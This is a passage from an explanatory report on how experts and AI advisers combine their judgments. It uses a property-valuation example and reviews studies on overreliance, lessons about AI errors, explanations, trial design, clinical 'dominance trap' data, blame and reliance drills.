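| Only the expert right | 85 | 17 | 76.5 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 105 | 35 | 78.5 |

Out of 1,000 cases, she keeps 59.5 more of her own right answers but loses 16 that she would have adopted from the AI. The net gain of 43.5 right answers raises her accuracy from 79.6% to about 84.0%.

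That is still slightly below the 84.5% she reached without explanations. If the firm had removed the explanations first, she would have been right in 73.5 of these 105 disagreements. The same lesson would then have added only 5 correct decisions, raising her accuracy to 85.0%. The lesson mostly corrects errors that the explanations caused, so a firm that can switch them off should probably try that before paying for training.

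The lesson works because the expert is right in 81% of the disagreements about renovated flats. She only has to recognise that a flat has been renovated and remember what to do, without becoming a better valuer or finding the flaw in a fluent rationale.

### Teaching with examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tested their method on questions about short passages from Wikipedia. Participants could answer a question themselves or press a button to use the AI's answer. The researchers first examined a leading model but found only a few small regions of error, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on the others.

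Two groups of 50 online workers took a 15-question test. One group learned from nine examples beforehand and did not see the AI's answers during the test. The comparison group had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match.

| | Taught | Untaught, AI's answer visible |
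|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

Taught workers did better than untaught workers on the questions they answered themselves, but worse on the ones they gave to the AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the taught workers, because the untaught workers had extra information. Untaught workers could also press the button to use the AI's answer when it matched their own, which took less effort than entering the answer themselves and would have raised their score on the questions they left to the AI.

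Workers had to write down a lesson after each example. The right lessons had the form "the AI is bad at music", but only 25 of the 50 workers found them, even though the AI's errors followed a very simple pattern. These 25 scored 62.8 on the test, and the others scored 53.5. Some of that gap may be because careful people both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

### Rules in plain language

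A later method gives people the rule instead of asking them to work it out. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) have a language model describe each region, then look for cases that the description gets wrong and ask for a better one. For one region of road images, the model first described highways at night in various weather conditions. The algorithm then found a similar image outside the region, a city street full of cars, and the model's final description was of a clear, uncongested highway at night.

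The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred images. In the other, they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model. The "reminder" in the table is a note, shown with each relevant case, that recommends using or ignoring the AI.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
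| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after lessons, with reminders | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, reminders only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points, and people took about six seconds per image instead of eight. But another group, which practised with feedback on examples from an older method, without descriptions, scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, so practice and feedback may account for some of the benefit.

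The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. The researchers suggest two reasons: the AI was far more accurate than the participants, and its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already warned people. Reminders without lessons seem to have made matters worse, though the evidence for that is weak. A firm that wants to save on training by putting the rules on the screen should first test whether that works.

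### Learning where the AI fails without scoring higher

Participants may have learned something from the exam lessons that their scores didn't show. Even if they knew the AI was probably wrong about a sociology question, they still had to answer it, and many couldn't. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) therefore reused the questions and lessons but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lessons, 18 of 20 participants were better at anticipating where the AI would fail.

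This is encouraging, but the study had no group that went without the lessons, and participants saw the same questions before and after them. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the researchers recruited after a pilot with online workers went badly.

The lessons also made participants' predictions about the AI worse on some topics. The share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on general facts. Participants seem to have applied lessons to questions they didn't fit. Similarly, a valuer who learns to distrust the AI on renovated flats could wrongly distrust it on any flat that has been freshly painted.

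Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which kinds of case deserve a lesson:

coverage = AI errors of this kind / all AI errors

error ratio = AI errors of this kind / right AI answers of this kind.

They consider a kind of problem worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the AI gets at least one in three of those problems wrong. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such kinds, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. If this is typical, there is less to teach about better models, because their remaining errors are more scattered.

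Finding the patterns automatically is also difficult. The researchers took patterns they already knew and scored how well several methods recovered them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The method behind the 2023 lessons scored 3.25 at best. Simply giving a language model all the failed cases and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5.

These measures leave out the expert's own errors, so a firm should adjust them. If the AI often fails on penthouses but the valuer does too, telling her to ignore the AI won't help. It is better to count how often each is right when they disagree, as with the 85 and 20 renovated flats.

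### A general warning about the AI

Instead of building lessons, a firm could give everyone a short tutorial on the AI's limits. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports that such a tutorial reduced overreliance in an experiment from *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022). A tutorial takes much less work than finding regions and doesn't require records of the valuers' past answers.

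But reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily make the expert more accurate. If a tutorial makes her more sceptical of all advice, and both her adoption rates fall equally, she becomes less accurate in Task B and very slightly less accurate in Task A, because the AI is right more often than she is. The lesson on renovated flats works better because it changes her behaviour only where she is usually right.

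The effect of warning people that the AI can be wrong also depends on how they rate their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of 249 people, a tutorial on the AI's fallibility helped those who overrated their ability but could hurt those who underrated it.

Some experts already trust the AI too little. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether praise for a student was effective, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When participants saw only the AI's answer and that answer was wrong, the tutors also got the case wrong 66% of the time, and the others 75.5%. But the tutors also overrode more of the AI's correct advice. Averaged over all versions of the task, the tutors were right 71.2% of the time and the others 74.7%. These tutors needed lessons on when to follow the AI, and another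 warning about its mistakes could have made them less accurate.

Teaching experts about specific AI failures may make them trust the AI more in other cases. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people about particular kinds of cases where the AI failed. People did not consistently correct those failures, but they relied more on the AI in other cases, which often raised their accuracy more than correcting the failures did. In Task A with explanations, this extra trust would hardly change the expert's accuracy. Outside the renovated flats, she is right in 161 of 245 disagreements, and she would be right in 160 if she always followed the AI.

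Letting people question the AI about its reasoning doesn't seem to replace teaching them when it is wrong. He and colleagues tested this with 306 people who judged loan applications. Some explored the AI's explanations on a dashboard and others through a conversation. People in the conversation groups understood the AI somewhat better and trusted it more, but people clearly overrelied on it in both formats, and did so more when a language model ran the conversation.

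### When a lesson stops working

A lesson can't help if the AI's errors have no pattern that the expert can recognise. If every kind of flat in Task A had the same balance of 170 cases to 180, no rule about kinds of flat would tell the valuer when to overrule the AI. The algorithm also can't produce a lesson for the flat with damp unless the firm adds the valuers' inspection notes, because the files it searches for patterns don't mention damp. Even without an algorithm, the firm could teach valuers that when they notice something on a visit that the AI has no data on, they shouldn't give way just because its reasons sound good.

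Updates to the AI can also make a lesson obsolete. On the maths problems that Stringham and colleagues studied, the number of kinds worth teaching ranged from one for GPT-4o to seven for Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppose an update to the AI in Task A fixes all 85 errors it made on renovated flats that the expert got right. The lesson no longer prevents any errors, but if she keeps following it, she still gets 16 flats wrong that the AI got right. The new version may also make new errors on flats where she has learned to trust it. The firm should repeat the four-group count after every update and withdraw lessons that no longer fit.

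The valuer may also forget the lessons. The experiments show little about how quickly this happens, because they tested people soon after teaching them. The Wikipedia workers had about 20 minutes for the lessons and the test, and Stringham and colleagues' participants finished within 75 minutes. In Mozannar and his colleagues' first experiment, people could see their written lessons during the test. In the second, they repeated any lesson whose example they had got wrong. A firm could keep a short list of current rules on the valuer's screen, though the results with reminders are a reason to test this too.

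Teaching should probably start early. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analyses a large collection of conversations with language models and finds that people settle into a small set of habits for phrasing requests within three to five sessions. It doesn't measure whether they check the answers, but a habit of signing off on answers without checking them could form just as quickly.

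### What people learn from the AI's explanations

Experts also learn from the AI without any lessons, because they see its explanations every day. They could pick up mistakes from these explanations even when the AI's advice is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Be Fooled* with 160 online participants who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian.

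Participants first classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, and finally six more alone. The AI's advice was always right, but in one group its explanations described features of the wrong style. After the test, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. The first-test figures below are calculated from the final scores and the reported gains.

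| Group | Alone, before | With help | Alone, after | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The data give little support to the claim in the paper's abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. People who had seen incorrect explanations improved by about 11 points and ended up roughly level with those who had seen only advice. They finished 9 points behind the group with correct explanations, but that difference could be due to chance, and they had started almost 7 points behind.

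There is better evidence that incorrect explanations damaged people's understanding. People who had seen them described the styles significantly less accurately than people who had seen only advice. This would matter to a valuer who has to justify a price to a client or train a junior colleague. Incorrect explanations can also do harm while people are using the AI. In the building experiment, they led to lower accuracy than correct ones. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) found that incorrect explanations affected both reliance and team performance among 136 people identifying birds.

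Correct explanations may not teach much either. In the building experiment, people who saw them improved about as much as people who saw only advice. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports that explanations considerably improved how well people classified images while they had the AI, but did not notably improve what they knew in the long term. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) studies a more promising design, in which the explanation contrasts the AI's answer with the one the person would probably have chosen.

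### Losing a skill

When the AI was withdrawn in the building experiment, accuracy fell by 20 points or more in every group that had used it. All three groups were still more accurate than before they had any help, so they had not lost skill. They had relied on the AI for answers they couldn't yet give themselves.

The participants were also beginners with little skill to lose, so the experiment can't show what happens to a valuer with 20 years of practice who stops working out prices herself. If her skill fades, cases that only she gets right become cases that she and the AI both get wrong, and a lesson about when to overrule the AI can't help her with those. A firm can check for this by having each valuer judge some flats without the AI every few months and comparing the results with her earlier record.

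### Teaching the AI what experts lack

Machine teaching can also mean improving the AI instead of the valuer. Which errors the firm corrects matters as much as how many. Suppose it can fix 50 of the AI's errors in Task A, raising the AI's own accuracy from 78% to 83%. It can fix errors on cases the valuer already gets right, or on the 50 cases that both get wrong. The table shows the gain in team accuracy from each choice if the valuer's adoption rates stay the same.

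| The expert's adoption rates | Fix errors where she is right | Fix errors where she is also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations (0.7 correct, 0.3 wrong) | +1.5 points | +3.5 points |
| With persuasive explanations (0.9 correct, 0.8 wrong) | +4.0 points | +4.5 points |

Without explanations, the expert already overrules most of the AI's errors when she knows the answer, so fixing those errors adds little. Fixing an error where she is also wrong gives her a right answer she didn't have, and she adopts it 70% of the time. With persuasive explanations, it matters much less which of the AI's errors are fixed, because she gives up most of her own right answers.

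The AI could even give up some right answers to gain others. Suppose retraining makes it right on 40 cases that it and the expert both used to get wrong, but wrong on 40 that both used to get right. Its own accuracy stays at 78%. Team accuracy rises by 1.6 points without explanations, from 84.5% to 86.1%, but by only 0.4 points with persuasive ones. The benefit of an AI designed to complement the expert therefore depends on her keeping her own right answers when the AI is wrong.

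To train an AI this way, developers can give more weight to cases that experts tend to get wrong. This requires a record of the experts' unaided answers, as learning to defer does. Hemmer and colleagues, for example, trained their complementary AI partly on people's answers. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag kept their AI fixed but suggest that future work could retrain it to account for how people learn about it.

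For an expert who overrelies, the firm may gain more by training the AI on what she already knows. In the example of the renovated flats, valuers could record each renovation, and the firm could retrain the AI on those records. If the AI then got all 85 of those flats right and made no new errors, team accuracy with persuasive explanations would rise from 79.6% to 86.4%, compared with 84.0% after the lesson. Real retraining would probably fix only some of the 85 errors, but those fixes would persist from one flat to the next, whereas an expert may forget the lesson.

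## Running a trial and judging the result

A firm can use past cases to estimate what its valuers and its AI could achieve together, but it has to watch the valuers use the system to learn how they respond to the advice. A trial is cheapest before adoption, though a firm that already uses the AI can run the same trial to decide whether to keep the explanations.

### Four results to compare

The firm needs four accuracy figures for the same kinds of flats: valuers alone, the AI alone, valuers with the AI's advice, and valuers with the advice and an explanation. It can calculate the AI's accuracy from the AI's outputs. For the other three, it should assign valuers to groups at random, since those who volunteer to see explanations may differ from their colleagues.

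The firm can't tell what the explanation adds without a group that sees only the advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, so the heatmap added only 0.8 of the 6 points gained, a difference that could easily be chance.

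A firm with enough valuers could add a group that sees faulty explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the features and their contributions and showed doctors these altered explanations in ten cases without telling them. If valuers respond to a shuffled bar chart as they do to a real one, the real chart's content isn't helping them.

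The firm should also record missed problems and false alarms separately, because a change in one can hide a change in the other. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 participants, measured how readily people gave one answer rather than the other with

c = −0.5 × (Z(H) + Z(F)).

For the valuer, H is the share of overpriced flats that she labels overpriced, and F is the share of other flats that she wrongly labels overpriced. Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. If half the flats are overpriced, H is 80% and F is 20%, she is right 80% of the time and c is 0. If explanations raise H to 90% and F to 30%, she is still right 80% of the time, but c falls to −0.38. She is now more likely to call any flat overpriced, which is an improvement if missing an overpriced flat costs the firm more than a false alarm.

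### Including enough AI errors

A trial in which the AI is always right can't measure overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot that used only cases with correct advice, to keep the study short. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could impair performance.

A sample with a few AI errors isn't much better. The valuer can give up a right answer only on flats that she gets right and the AI gets wrong, and in Task B there are about two of these in every 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in her wrong adoption rate from 30% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 93 judgements of such flats in each group. That means about 550 ordinary judgements per group in Task A and 4,650 in Task B, or more if a few valuers make all of them, because one person's judgements tend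 to be alike.

Detecting an effect that depends on whether the AI is right can also require many participants. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports a calculation that it needed 340 participants, 85 for each kind of support, to have an 82% chance of detecting a small effect of this sort.

It is cheaper to include more AI errors than valuers would normally meet. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, did this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it, half of which contained predictions that the researchers had marked as harmful. About nine in ten of the marked predictions were wrong. On these, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without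 AI and 50% with it. (The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have had some effect. Randomly assigned groups avoid this problem.)

The firm then has to correct for the unusual mix when it calculates averages. The explanations in the experiment with medical students would have looked less useful, or even harmful, if the AI had been wrong more often. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* similarly reweighted its results to a population in which 0.6% of women have cancer, because 95 of the 220 women in its sample had it.

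The planted errors should be real ones from past cases, since invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. Valuers also need time to get used to the AI, because people may trust it more after it has been right for a while. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions they saw were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 79.7% and 19.8% of the time. The suggestions didn't come from a working AI, and a system that is wrong in 30% of cases might lose its users' trust in practice.

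A firm that plans to divide cases between people and an AI should test that design too. Developers of such systems often assume that people will do as well on the cases the AI passes to them as they do when working without it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with a third condition, in which clinicians did not see the marked predictions and were told that the AI was deferring to them. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and clinicians left more patients without treatment they needed. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

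### Recording the expert's own answer

To see whether advice changed the valuer's mind, the firm needs to know what she thought before she saw it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the person gives an answer and a confidence rating, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer and a new rating.

But committing to an answer can make people less willing to change it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight had to record their own first. The accuracy figures below cover only findings on which radiologists normally agree.

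| | AI's answers shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They took about as long as the others but found the AI less useful. The groups were small, so the differences in accuracy are uncertain. Still, if the firm plans to show valuers the AI's advice immediately, a trial in which they answer first may understate both the benefits and the harms of that advice.

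The firm can't avoid this by asking valuers for their own answers afterwards. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, point out that a clinician who has seen the AI's evidence of cancer can't forget it and judge the scan afresh. The unaided answers would have to come from other clinicians. A firm can combine the two approaches by comparing random groups to measure the effect on accuracy, and having some valuers answer first to see which answers change.

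The valuer's answer must also stay hidden from the AI, at least if the AI is a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 70 doctors in which one group gave the model their own diagnoses along with the case. Although the model had instructions to analyse the case independently first, in a sample of those cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A valuer could mistake such agreement for confirmation when the AI had partly copied her answer.

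People may also behave differently if they know who will see the results. In the field experiment *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed fewer AI recommendations when an HR evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The difference was equivalent to overturning 14% of the recommendations accepted by workers whose reliance was hidden. The firm should therefore hide individual results from managers during the trial and tell the valuers that it is doing so.

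### Eight patterns

Adding the final decision to the four-group count splits each group in two, which gives eight patterns. Campagner and colleagues use these patterns to work out when a team beats both the expert and the AI. The counts below come from one of their seven clinical studies, in which radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | What happened | Decisions |
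|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both were wrong and nothing improved | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The expert corrected a shared mistake | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She refused right advice | 238 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | She adopted right advice | 46 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She gave up a right answer | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She kept a right answer | 202 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | She dropped a shared right answer | 11 |
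| Right | Right | Right | She kept a shared right answer | 947 |

Across these 1,548 decisions, the radiologists' first answers were right 76% of the time, the AI's answers 80% and the radiologists' final answers 77%. The AI helped them a little, but they would have been right more often if they had always used its answer.

Campagner and colleagues state two conditions for avoiding this. "Human Correction" means that when experts overrule the AI, they are right more often than wrong. The radiologists failed this condition, because they kept a correct answer against the AI's advice 202 times but rejected correct advice 238 times. "Algorithmic Correction" means that when experts switch to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong. The radiologists met this condition, since the AI was right in 46 of these switches and wrong in 21.

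Suppose the expert never changes an answer that she and the AI share. Compared with the AI alone, the team gains a right answer each time she rightly overrules the AI and loses one each time she wrongly overrules it. Compared with the expert alone, the team gains a right answer each time she rightly switches to the AI's answer and loses one each time she wrongly switches. The team therefore beats both of them exactly when she overrules the AI rightly more often than wrongly and also switches rightly more often than wrongly.

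A more general version of the theorem covers cases where the person changes an answer she shared with the AI. Each condition must then hold by more than the number of shared right answers she drops minus the number of shared mistakes she corrects. In the knee study, that difference is 11 − 1 = 10. Algorithmic Correction held by 25, so the final answers included 15 more correct decisions than the first ones (25 − 10). Human Correction fell short by 36, so the final answers included 46 fewer correct decisions than the AI's (36 + 10).

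### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

The team beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone only in the last three studies in the table. In each pair of numbers, the first is the number of times the doctors were right to overrule the AI or switch to its answer, and the second is the number of times they were wrong to do so.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final | Overruled the AI: right, wrong | Switched to the AI: right, wrong |
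|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202, 238 | 46, 21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71, 102 | 71, 12 |
| Risk of bleeding, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410, 649 | 376, 75 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336, 350 | 184, 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494, 345 | 174, 141 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954, 251 | 827, 540 |
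| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45, 9 | 38, 5 |

All four failures fell short on Human Correction, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's ability to correct it. They suggest making people think harder before accepting the AI's advice, such as by having them answer before they see it.

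The counts suggest that the doctors instead relied on the AI too little. In the knee study, the radiologists kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases where only they were right, but they also refused 238 of the 284 pieces of advice that would have corrected a mistake. In each of the other three failures, too, doctors wrongly refused advice more than five times as often as they wrongly gave up a right answer. They had given their own answers before seeing the advice, which may have made them more reluctant to switch.

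The starting accuracies explain much of the difference between success and failure. In the small-bowel study, doctors adopted about 34% of the advice that would have corrected them and gave up 15% of the answers that only they had right. In the colitis study, the figures were 34% and 22%, so those doctors made slightly worse use of the advice. But with the AI's help they still did better than either the doctors or the AI alone, because they were already more accurate than the AI and needed to gain only a little from it.

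Fixing overreliance would have helped the knee radiologists little. If they had never given up a right answer, their final accuracy would have risen from 77.3% to 78.6%, still below the AI's 80.2%. If they had instead accepted half of the right advice they refused, without accepting any more wrong advice, their accuracy would have reached about 85%. To do that, they needed evidence of where the AI was reliable.

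### Too much reliance, too little, or the wrong cases?

Guo and colleagues separate two kinds of loss that can measure this difference. Reliance loss comes from adopting the AI's answer too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from adopting it in the wrong cases.

The knee radiologists disagreed with the AI in 507 cases and adopted its answer in 67 of them. The AI was right in 284 of the 507 cases and the radiologists' own answer was right in the other 223, so an ideal chooser would get all 507 right. An ideal chooser who could adopt only 67 of the AI's answers would get 67 + 223 = 290 right. The radiologists got 248 right. Their reliance loss is therefore 507 − 290 = 217 cases and their discrimination loss is 290 − 248 = 42, so most of the loss came from adopting too few of the AI's answers.

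Scans don't always contain enough information to tell who is right, so Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower standard. They group similar cases and let the ideal chooser know only whether the person or the AI tends to do better in each group. Even if all the cases in the knee study were treated as one group, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, which would give 284 right answers. By either standard, the radiologists followed the AI too rarely.

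Guo and colleagues also reanalysed three published experiments. On Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, people relied on the AI somewhat more than the ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the AI less in general would have helped little.

In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, even someone who always knew whether to go with the human's answer or the AI's would hardly have beaten the AI alone. An experiment like that can't show much about complementarity, and a firm with a similar task could consider automating it instead of running a trial of explanations.

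The third experiment tested the effect of answering first when people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Answering first lowered reliance loss but slightly raised discrimination loss. People came closer to the right amount of reliance but didn't get better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

### Who takes the blame for errors the AI causes

The AI can improve decisions in a trial and still leave the people who have to use it worse off. Lehner and Yeo give the example of Cruise's self-driving taxis in San Francisco. A safety report in September 2023 found that they caused 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged the person about 20 feet while pulling over. A human driver would not have done that. California withdrew the taxis' licence, and General Motors later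 ended the project.

Lehner and Yeo's main example is an invented hospital that uses AI to help detect cancer. Among 1,000 patients, doctors without AI would miss 55 cancers. With AI they would miss 40, because it leads them to find 25 they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. Lehner and Yeo give each outcome a value for the hospital, such as −10 for a missed cancer and +1 for correctly clearing a healthy patient. On outcomes alone, the expected value per patient rises from 0.18 without AI to 0.40 with it.

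They then add the consequences of blame. A missed cancer usually leads to a review, which they assume has an 80% chance of finding that the doctor would have been right without the AI. They count that finding as a loss of 30, to cover consequences such as a malpractice suit. Nobody reviews a correct diagnosis to see whether the AI deserves the credit, so they assume that the hospital recognizes the AI's contribution in only 1% of the cancers found thanks to it. With these and two smaller effects, the expected value falls to 0.15, below the 0.18 without AI. Patients would benefit from the AI, but a hospital that cared only about its own interests would not use it.

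The result depends on the invented numbers. If the penalty for a discovered AI-caused miss were below about 26, the hospital would still gain from using the AI. Fuller records could change the result even more. If the hospital noticed 80% of the changes the AI caused, good and bad, the expected value would be about 0.51, using the same generous credit for successes.

Lehner and Yeo find that the problem gets worse as complementarity rises. When the doctor and the AI are right about different patients, the AI changes more of her decisions, so it causes more successes and more failures. Patients gain as long as successes outnumber failures, but the failures draw more attention. In one simulation, the AI decided the roughly 65% of cases in which it was confident, and doctors judged the rest. At the highest complementarity, patients gained almost twice as much as they did from the AI alone, but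 the hospital's own position was at its worst.

Explanations had a similar effect in the simulations. In one setup, the AI decided a case alone only when it was confident that cancer was present, and doctors judged the rest without help. The AI then caused almost no missed cancers, and the blame nearly disappeared. Showing doctors the AI's advice and explanations in the remaining cases improved results for patients further. But it also led some doctors to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided, and the blame returned. The simulations assumed these effects of explanations rather than measuring them.

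When Lehner and Yeo halved the cost of a miss caused by the AI, explanations benefited both patients and the hospital. Both also benefited from a design in which the doctor judged every case first and consulted the AI only when she was unsure, although this took more work.

A firm can use its trial to estimate how often people change a right first answer to a wrong one, and how often they change a wrong first answer to a right one. In the knee study, the first happened in 21 + 11 = 32 decisions and the second in 46 + 1 = 47. A valuation firm could report both figures together and decide, before adopting the AI, how it will treat a valuer who follows wrong advice after a proper check. The recorded first answers would also help in a dispute, because people looking back at an error often overestimate how likely they were to have avoided it.

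### Checking after adoption

Trial results go out of date as the AI changes and valuers form habits. Campagner and colleagues recommend monitoring disagreements and corrections as well as accuracy. The firm can immediately see how often valuers accept the AI's advice, but a rise may mean that the AI has improved or that valuers have stopped checking it. To find out which, the firm could have valuers value a small random sample of flats before they see the AI's advice, and compare their valuations with sale prices as these become available.

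Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a faster test, which they compare to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. In a reliance drill, the firm secretly puts a mistake into the AI's output and checks whether the user reports it. They define overreliance as following advice on a problem the user would have solved better alone, so the mistake has to be one the user could catch. For example, the firm could choose a flat where the valuer has already noted damp, change the AI's output from "overpriced" to "not overpriced", and stop the valuation before it reaches the client.

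One drill is weak evidence about any one valuer. A valuer who defers to the AI on 30% of such flats would still pass three drills in a row about a third of the time. It makes more sense to pool the results and look for a problem across the firm.

Hunter and colleagues advise firms to assess the risks first, and to use a separate training system if they couldn't reliably stop a planted mistake in time. They also advise firms to tell users about the drill afterwards and explain its purpose, since people may become anxious, start to distrust good advice or turn to AI tools that the firm doesn't monitor. The proposal is plausible, but they report no experiment showing that drills improve decisions. Drills also test only for overreliance. Valuers who behaved like the knee radiologists would pass most drills, and the firm would miss its larger problem unless it also tracked how often valuers rejected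 correct advice.

### From results to a decision

The firm should decide before the trial which comparison matters most and how large a difference would change its plans. If the margin of error includes both a useful gain and a serious loss, the firm should collect more cases before acting. More than one row of the table may apply, so a firm could, for example, remove an explanation and also teach its valuers about renovated flats.

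| Result of the trial | What to do | What to monitor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Valuers do better with the explanation than with advice alone, and better than the AI | Keep the explanation | Both adoption rates, on flats where valuers answer first |
| Valuers do worse with the explanation because they give up more right answers | Remove it, or replace it with something they can check, such as comparable sales | Wrong adoption, with drills if the firm can run them safely |
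| The explanation makes no clear difference | Leave it out, unless clients or the law require one | Results for each kind of flat, in case gains and losses cancel out |
| Valuers refuse a lot of right advice but keep most of their own right answers | Change the display to show how accurate they and the AI have been on each kind of flat | Correct adoption, and whether wrong adoption rises with it |
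| Valuers follow the AI about often enough but on the wrong flats, and its errors have a pattern they can recognise | Teach them the pattern | The same kinds of flat after every AI update |
| Valuers choose poorly, but the file predicts well who will be right | Divide the cases | Valuers' accuracy on the flats they receive, and a random sample of the AI's |
| Valuers with advice do worse than the AI, and only they are right on very few flats | Let the AI decide, if the law and the cost of rare errors allow it | A random sample of flats that valuers judge without AI |
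| Valuers do worse with advice than alone | Withdraw the advice | New versions of the AI, with a fresh trial before any return |
| Decisions improve, but valuers take the blame for errors the AI causes | Keep the AI, and change how the firm reviews errors or offer the AI as a second opinion | Errors and corrections that the AI causes, reported together |
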